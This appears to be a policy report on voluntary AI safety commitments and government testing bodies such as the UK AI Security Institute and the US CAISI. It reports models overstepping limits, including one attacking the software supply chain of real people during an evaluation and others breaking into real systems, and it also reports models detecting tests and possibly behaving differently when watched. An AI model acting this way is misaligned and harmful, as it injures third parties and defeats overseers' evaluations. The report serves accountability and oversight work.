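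The questionnaire has seven parts, covering how an organisation identifies risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, what it tells the public, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it labels AI-made content, what safety research it funds, and how its work benefits society. Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies. The OECD publishes these self-reports online in a common format, but it does not test the models or inspect the records behind the answers.

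The OECD analysed those first 20 submissions in September 2025. It found that large technology companies described more advanced methods of assessing risk than other organisations did, especially for risks to society as a whole, and that few of the other organisations used technical tools to mark AI-made content. The 20 organisations volunteered to report, so they are unlikely to be typical of the industry.

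Asking every company the same questions still improves on the elections accord, where each company chose what to count. It also makes it easier to notice which companies have not taken part, and the Future of Life Institute includes participation among its indicators.

Political support for the Hiroshima process may be weakening. Governments updated its reporting framework in May 2026, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* points out that the G7 leaders' later texts did not mention the process.

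### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced another declaration. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Seoul and Hiroshima commitments as groundwork.

The list of signers changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and says others can still join. Government.nl's later *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, for a total of nine countries, but lists only nine companies. It no longer includes the Japanese developer Sakana AI and doesn't explain why. Google and Meta, which both signed at Seoul, did not sign in Paris, and neither did the United States or China, according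 to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

All the signers of the declaration together commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation by third parties. The paragraph addressed to developers is much weaker on outside testing. It commits them only to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows little outside testing could argue that this is its existing practice.

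Developers commit more firmly to building mechanisms that can shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. An auditor with access could test whether such a mechanism exists and works. The declaration does not specify who would get that access.

It also sets no deadlines for the signers' commitments to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and build a shared public repository. Stanciuc notes that the signers did not agree on shared risk limits either, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks effective enforcement.

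Companies continue to sign such texts. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among those that signed the Dumfries House Principles in early December. These ten principles for responsible development followed a meeting with King Charles III.

Declarations of this kind can reasonably be defended as a first step. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, described the Seoul commitments as progress that would still need regulation alongside it. Governments can agree a declaration much faster than a treaty, and companies may accept voluntary terms they would oppose in a bill. Once one company publishes a provision, its competitors find it harder to call it impossible.

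Seoul's record partly supports this. Only three of the twelve published frameworks existed before the summit, and several of the others appeared just before the deadline, which suggests it had some effect. When the EU and California later wrote rules that refer to safety frameworks, lawmakers had existing ones to build on.

Even so, voluntary commitments meant as a first step can end up replacing mandatory ones. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry in 2024 whether voluntary commitments were enough, and when it would push for mandatory ones, the ministry answered that the agreements "speak for themselves". By then, three of four developers had reportedly not given Britain's testers the pre-release access they had promised in an earlier voluntary commitment.

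The Paris Call gives outsiders less to check than the Seoul commitments did, because it doesn't require signers to produce a particular document by a set date. Governments could still add such a requirement. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. If signers had to publish evaluation results by a set date, outsiders could hold them to it.

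## The UK AI Security Institute: testing by agreement

The governments behind the Seoul commitments did not appoint anyone to check compliance, but one of them, Britain, already had a team that could test the signers' models. The AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, began as a small research group in mid-2023. The government launched it as an institute that November, when it hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park.

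The institute's founding mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two reasons for the state to do this work itself: developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality, and only governments could test for dangers to national security, because such tests draw on very sensitive knowledge.

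The institute is a research body, not a regulator. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, compared it with the EU's AI Office and found that both had the job of evaluating models, but only the AI Office also supervised the application of rules and investigated possible breaches. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, add that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill.

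The institute can test anything already on the market without asking the developer. It needs the developer's consent to test anything an ordinary customer cannot get, such as a model before its release or a version without safeguards. Companies do not have to declare their models to the institute, so it has no register that it could use to identify undeclared ones.

### Staff, money and computing power

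By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute listed more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding per financial year and over £15 million for research grants. It also had priority access to public supercomputers worth more than £1.5 billion, which other researchers use too. With this access, the institute can run large tests without using a developer's machines.

The technical team had just over 30 people in May 2024, and several of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with attracting top technical people while paying less than private companies. Few public bodies have managed this, but hiring from AI companies also means that some staff are testing former colleagues' work.

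The institute may receive more money. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the latest Budget set aside a further £500 million, to be shared between tests of frontier models, cyber defences that use AI, and the protection of local services such as schools and hospitals, but it does not say how much will go to the institute.

### An evaluation from start to finish

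An evaluation before release starts with an agreement between the institute and the developer. For example, the institute has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and a continuing collaboration with Anthropic. The material a company provides depends on what the institute wants to test. According to the institute, Anthropic and OpenAI supplied non-public tools and details of how their safeguards work for its research on safeguards.

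The developer then gives the testers a snapshot, a saved version of a model that may still be changing. No law sets a minimum testing period, so the testers get whatever time the company's release schedule leaves. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was about a week.

Staff choose tests from several fields, including hacking, chemistry and biology, the strength of safeguards, and models' ability to act on their own or evade control. The institute's 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, is an example of its hacking tests. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of the institute's own post, describes the evaluation's design and main results.

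One part of the testing used capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

The other part was a simulated attack on a company's network, called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

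In May the institute tested a newer version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulation that no model had completed before, in three of ten, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be luck, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of progress.

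The developer gets the findings and can use them to repair its safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that evaluations before release have uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. This is probably the institute's most direct effect on safety, but much of it is hidden from the public because nobody wants to publish a working attack before the company has fixed the flaw.

In its early account of its approach, the AI Safety Institute said it would publish only a selection of its results. It would keep the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests, and would hold back proprietary and security-related material. The institute may therefore have tested a model, and found problems with it, without publishing an evaluation.

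The company decides whether to release the model. Anthropic, for example, itself decided that Mythos Preview was too powerful for general release. As the trade association techUK (2024) told its members, the institute never meant its evaluations to label models "safe" or "unsafe". The institute's figures could inform such a decision, but three successes in ten would breach a commitment only if the developer had set a limit in advance.

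### When a model suspects a test

The hacking tests measure what a model can do, while alignment evaluations measure whether it behaves as its developers intend, usually by giving it an opportunity to misbehave. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed four models in simulated scenarios as research assistants inside an AI company and checked whether they sabotaged safety research. The institute later ran an improved version of this evaluation on pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7.

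Testers learn little about how a model usually behaves if it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) expects models that behave well only during tests to become harder to catch as their abilities improve.

Recent models often detect tests, or at least consider the possibility. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

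Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%, but it measures something narrower. The company's reviewers use tools that read a model's internal activity, and they count a transcript only if the model treats the situation as a test and this affects a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports 32% for Claude Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5 on that measure. The 43% is compatible with the earlier figure because a model can consider that it is being tested, and even say so, without acting any differently.

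Whether Mythos 5.2 acts differently when it suspects a test matters more than how often it suspects one, but much less is known about it. As cheema complains, Anthropic published almost nothing on whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The effect is hard to measure because the model suspects a test in 96% of runs. That leaves only about four runs in a hundred to compare with the rest, and those four are likely to be unusual scenarios, so the comparison would be unreliable.

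This problem weakens some kinds of evidence about compliance more than others. It is no harder than before to check whether a company ran an evaluation it promised. Success in a test of ability also remains good evidence, because a model cannot fake completing a 32-step attack. Reassuring results are weaker evidence than before, whether the model behaved well or failed, perhaps deliberately, at something dangerous. Companies rely on these results when they say that a model's risks are below their thresholds.

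In July 2026, during one of the institute's hacking evaluations with internet access, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others will install) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that the attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

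The accident is also evidence about the institute's capacity. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, the minister for AI said that existing security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this incident and others at OpenAI and Anthropic (Narayan, 2026). The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated, published the results and began to tighten internet access and monitor its tests in real time. That was a creditable response, but because the institute asks companies for their most dangerous models, it has to be at least as careful with them as the companies are.

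If tests before release have become less reliable, checkers need evidence from after release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents and renewing permission at intervals. Most of this requires continuing access to a company's records, which is harder to obtain voluntarily than a week with a new model. Monitoring may also become less effective. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that allow a monitor to catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected.

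### Regulators with more power and fewer specialists

Some British regulators do have the power to demand information. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, can require it from online services and fine them up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, can order an organisation to hand over information or submit to an audit, and can impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

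These powers cover particular harms and apply to an AI company only when it causes one. In January 2026 Ofcom began investigating X after people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of others. It could do so because the images were appearing on X, which the Act regulates. Neither regulator has a general duty to find out whether an unreleased model could help someone attack a power station, and neither could punish a company merely for breaking its Seoul commitments.

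The UK's regulators also have less money for AI expertise than the institute does. In 2024 the government announced £10 million to build AI skills across its regulators, less than a sixth of what the institute now receives every year. A committee of MPs called the sum clearly insufficient.

In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that regulators differed widely in how ready they were for AI. It suggested a common hub, housed in a politically independent institution, where regulators could pool knowledge, train staff and call on specialists. Sharing specialists makes sense because their skills are scarce. A small regulator may need a machine learning expert for only a few cases a year, and could neither attract nor fully occupy one of its own.

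A more modest step followed in 2024, when four regulators, including Ofcom and the Information Commissioner, opened a joint pilot service that answered companies' questions about rules that spanned more than one regulator's remit. This spared companies four separate enquiries, but the service was set up to advise them, not inspect them.

The AI Security Institute could fill part of the gap, and already does in places. Narayan told Parliament that it would supply evidence and technical expertise for revisions to UK cyber-security rules. The institute has also published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help set requirements for private evaluation firms as well, which Britain's national accreditation body could then certify. They concede that this would need a political decision to widen the institute's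 remit, and warn against overstretching its technical staff.

Companies show the institute their unreleased models and the details of their safeguards partly because it cannot fine them. If the institute worked more closely with regulators and passed what it learned to Ofcom, companies would have a reason to show it less.

### What goodwill can and cannot secure

The main argument for leaving access voluntary is that a law can require a company to hand over a model and a set of documents, but it is much harder to write one that makes engineers explain which safeguards worry them or help a tester get the best out of an unfamiliar system. Companies that expect a penalty also tend to respond through lawyers. The institute says its relationships with developers give it "privileged access to their development approaches" and a part in supporting their safety decisions.

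Voluntary testing also started sooner. Thurnherr and colleagues recorded that by March 2025 the institute had evaluated 16 models, while the EU's AI Office, which had legal backing, had done no technical evaluations and was still recruiting a lead scientific adviser. The comparison is slightly unfair to the EU, whose rules for these models had not yet taken effect.

The objection to testing by agreement is that a company can stop cooperating whenever it likes. By 2024, three developers had reportedly failed to give the institute the access they had promised, and a more serious case followed in autumn 2026.

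On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. An American official defended the request to Politico by saying "they're American companies". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gave a more practical motive, to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

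The White House soon relented. On 11 October, 17 days after the request was first reported, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access, according to the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government. By then the three September models had been on the market for almost three weeks, so any tests of them that began in October came too late to inform their release.

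Neither company needed to break a rule for this to happen, and the institute had no way to object. A British law might not have prevented it. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company facing a conflicting request from the White House might well delay its British launch. A legal power would be more useful against a developer that simply did not want to be tested. The institute could still work by agreement and use the power only when agreement failed. The EU has an arrangement of this kind, with a power to demand access if its voluntary code is not enough.

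In the King's Speech of July 2024, the British government promised to seek legislation placing requirements on developers of the most powerful models, and ministers later spoke of putting the institute on a statutory footing. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but did not commit it to a bill on frontier models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that giving the institute a power to compel would still require legislation.

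The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is moving forward, toughens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Cabinet Office is considering adding AI measures, such as ways to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. These would give officials more information about what goes wrong in hospitals and power companies, but the Cabinet Office's announcement includes no right for the institute to test a developer's model.

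On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing their risks, and made this one of four aims for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The same day, the institute acknowledged "significant limitations" in current safety methods and said there was no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline.

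## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: testing under a confidential framework

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, like its British counterpart, depends on companies' consent, but it has much less money. An intelligence agency now decides which models need the closest review.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, most recently in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

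### A small centre without a permanent head

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISI's official duties. CAISI is industry's main contact in the government for testing, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models. The listed duties do not include checking whether companies keep their promises. CAISI must also represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which is an awkward duty for a body that is supposed to test the same companies impartially.

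NIST's page gives no budget or staff numbers for CAISI. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has filled in since. Two former officials told AP that CAISI's staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politics or industry influence the findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more money and attention.

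CAISI extends its capacity by working with companies. Its partnership with Scale AI, a data and testing company, produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The partnership gives CAISI expertise it might struggle to afford, but Scale, which signed the White House commitments in 2023, now helps write the government's tests.

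### The testing agreements

The centre announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They provide for joint research and for government evaluations before and after a model's release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that developers may also supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

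The Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link led first to an error page and later to CAISI's site. The department did not explain the removal, and nothing suggests that the agreements lapsed.

In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI keep publishing where possible (U.S. Senate, 2026).

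CAISI published evaluations of two Chinese models in July, and by December it was seeking comments on draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps its users, as NIST announced. AP's November report that the centre had stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad. But the July reports included American models only for comparison. In a complaint to the Commerce Secretary, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) said they also left out findings on propaganda and censorship, which the administration had told CAISI to study in its own AI plan.

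### The order of 2 June

The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order behind the pause, gave the Treasury, defence and homeland security departments 60 days to do two things.

They had to develop classified benchmarks for models' advanced hacking abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides which models qualify. The order does not mention CAISI, and the Commerce Department is only consulted, through the director of NIST.

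They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" that will receive the model early. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that gave the agencies two days would still comply. The order counts back from the planned release to other trusted partners, which could come before the public release that press reports generally cited. This may help explain the White House's request in September to hold new models back from British testers.

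The order defines covered models by their hacking ability alone. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not meet the definition, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

An earlier draft of the order called for 90 days of access. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the White House postponed the signing in May after companies complained of overregulation, and that the final version cut the period to 30 days. If the agencies got all 30 days, they would still have about four times as long as outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

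### What sources say about the framework

A White House official said the framework was complete by its 1 August deadline, but would not describe it. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and the official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. What the public knows comes mostly from anonymous accounts of those meetings in Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

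- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term.
- It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download.
- During the review, models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and employees have limited access.
- Officials from several parts of the government carry out the review.

Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. This makes it more likely that the tested model is the one customers get, but leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find.

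Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets the limit on employees to mean that a company's own staff could not freely use the model during the review. If so, the framework would restrict internal use, which most of the commitments in earlier sections barely address. Only someone with access to the usage logs could check whether a company complied.

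On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework, in a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026). They ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The framework was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and the White House appears not to have released it since.

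### Voluntary testing with export controls behind it

Companies may have less freedom to refuse than the order suggests. In mid-June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not immediately tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Senators quoted by CyberScoop complained that the two sides then negotiated in private for 18 days.

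Later that month OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. In the same article, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls the arrangement a "soft compliance system". In her view, a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk.

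Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the American system for vetting models has little influence over outcomes. This is a fair criticism of CAISI, but the government as a whole influenced two major releases in June by restricting who could use the models. That power is different from a right to demand test results or documents, and a company can comply with such restrictions without anyone establishing whether it kept its safety promises.

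### What an outsider can verify

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much more an outsider can learn from a published evaluation. GLM-5.2 is an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, so CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers without needing the developer's consent. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's benchmark results to check that its setup worked.

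One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome and scores how far the model gets in turning each one into an attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI also checked a claim by the developer, Z.ai, that the model's coding ability was between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a private test that the model could not have seen in training, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

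The table compares what the public can learn from this report with what it can learn about an American model under the confidential framework.

| Question | Closed American model under the framework | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the government receive the model? | Only if the company or an official says so | Yes; CAISI downloaded it |
| What did testers examine? | Hacking ability, by classified tests against a classified threshold | Named tests of hacking, coding, science, mathematics and safeguards; some questions kept private |
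| What did they find? | Unknown, unless someone chooses to disclose it | Scores with margins of error |
| Did the findings change the release? | Visible if the company delays or restricts the model, though the reason may not be | No; the report came out a month after release |

Companies sometimes disclose that they have submitted a model. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports Google's July announcement that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Officials have been less forthcoming. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director declined in August to name the participating companies. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company that has said nothing submitted its model, and there is no public list of covered models to check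 submissions against.

The GLM-5.2 report also contains some indirect evidence that American companies have cooperated with CAISI. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers cannot do this, so Anthropic and OpenAI presumably gave CAISI special access. The report does not establish whether they did so before the models were released.

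Publication also lets outsiders check the evaluators' work. GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench was 21.4% in its own report but 24% in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which came out six days later. The difference does not change CAISI's conclusions, and a change in the setup may explain it, but outsiders can notice it and ask about it, which they could not do if the scores were classified.

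### How much needs to be secret

The best argument for secrecy is that developers can train a model on test questions that circulate widely, after which a good score means little. Scale's policy chief gave this reason for holding back the DualChem questions. Publishing hacking benchmarks may also reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about. Budd wanted CAISI to publish but supported the NSA's involvement because of the agency's expertise and the danger that foreign states would steal or tamper with American technology. The British institute's reasons for withholding some results, such as protecting companies' secrets and not exposing unrepaired flaws, also apply to CAISI.

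These reasons do not obviously justify keeping the procedure secret. An attacker would gain little from knowing which office reviews a model, how a company can dispute a decision, or what happens if it declines to take part. Scale kept the DualChem questions private and still published overall results. The White House could likewise name the models it reviews and describe the general outcome.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with this arrangement. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, objects to putting this work inside the national security apparatus. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears too much formal oversight and told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Publication would help both of them test their suspicions.

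Smaller developers worry about unequal treatment. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft of the framework, while companies that officials did not invite in August could not read the finished version. Developers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. But companies outside the framework avoid a review of up to 30 days, which could help them catch up with larger rivals. Some experts told Axios that Chinese developers might benefit most, because they make many of the best open models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

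Nobody outside the process can yet tell which effect is larger. The government will share the framework's details only with participants, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), but an uninvited company would need to know the eligibility rules and confidentiality terms before deciding whether to take part.

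## The 2026 White House accord and what outside auditors can establish

Under the confidential framework of August 2026, government officials examine individual models before release. The following month, six companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors to examine their safety controls. The 2023 White House commitments provided for outside testers but made nobody responsible for checking whether companies complied, so the auditor's role is the new accord's most important addition.

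The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Elon Musk signed for xAI, but the White House has since listed its parent company, SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the first to sign in 2023, are not among the six companies.

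### Four layers of control

The text takes up about a page, followed by a page of signatures. It calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry, and that keep models from entering computer systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work as intended and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
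3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

According to Mascellino, the signers will also hold regular meetings to work out common safety standards.

The wording about unintended access follows incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed in 2026. Anthropic's case illustrates what an audit of controls could establish. In four hacking evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, Claude models broke into real third-party systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

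Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for such cases. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with the evaluation group METR, it found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case of similar severity.

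An auditor can determine whether a test environment is connected to the internet, because the answer does not depend on how the model behaves. A control failed in January, and the company learned of it in August only because it was preparing files for an outsider. If nobody had noticed the gap, METR would have received an incomplete set of transcripts. An auditor who relies on the company to collect the evidence may never find out what is missing. The later search was much wider, but its reassuring result depends partly on Claude's judgement of how other Claude models behaved.

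### Controls that work "as intended"

Under the accord, the auditor is to assess whether a company's controls are operating as intended, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). That assessment does not cover whether the controls were intended to do enough. Suppose a company designs a monitor to catch one in ten attempts to misuse its model. An auditor could test the monitor, confirm that it catches one in ten, and truthfully report that it works as intended. In the terms Homewood and colleagues use, the company would have passed a test of compliance, although nine out of ten attempts would still succeed.

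To judge whether controls are adequate, an auditor needs a standard that the company did not write for itself. The accord leaves the six signers to set standards in their own meetings. They could agree on demanding common rules, since a company that already has strong controls gains little from letting its competitors keep weak ones. They could also agree only to what all six already do.

### The deadlines agreed in December

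The accord gave no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the six companies had agreed with its AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The table lists the deadlines, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), and what an outsider could confirm about each.

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could confirm |
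|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | That the company announced a team, but not what the team does |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it, but not the terms of the contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the roadmap appeared, and how specific it is |
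| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | Nothing, unless the company reports on the meeting |

These dates improve on most earlier voluntary commitments, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. However, only the roadmap is certain to be public, and the promise about the board committee is merely to "aim" to meet.

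The order of the steps may also cause trouble, because each company must hire its auditor up to a month before it must have standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor could use that month to point out weaknesses in the draft standards, but it would later have to judge controls that it had helped to design.

As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline. A board committee could therefore satisfy the commitment by reviewing compliance in January without any audit findings.

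### What the accord does not define

The strongest criticism of the accord's third layer comes from the assurance industry, which examines companies' controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord does not specify who is qualified to conduct assessments, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore fulfil the same commitment through audits of very different quality.

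Desai gives the example of a developer that hires a firm, agrees a narrow scope with it and gets a favourable report. If major risks lay outside the scope, customers might mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system. If the firm had also helped to design the controls, its objectivity would be in doubt. The accord does not rule out either arrangement.

The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the accord does not require a company to publish them or set any penalty for a breach. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The board committee can demand an explanation from executives and could dismiss them, which is more than any body could do under the Seoul commitments, but the committee is part of the company it oversees.

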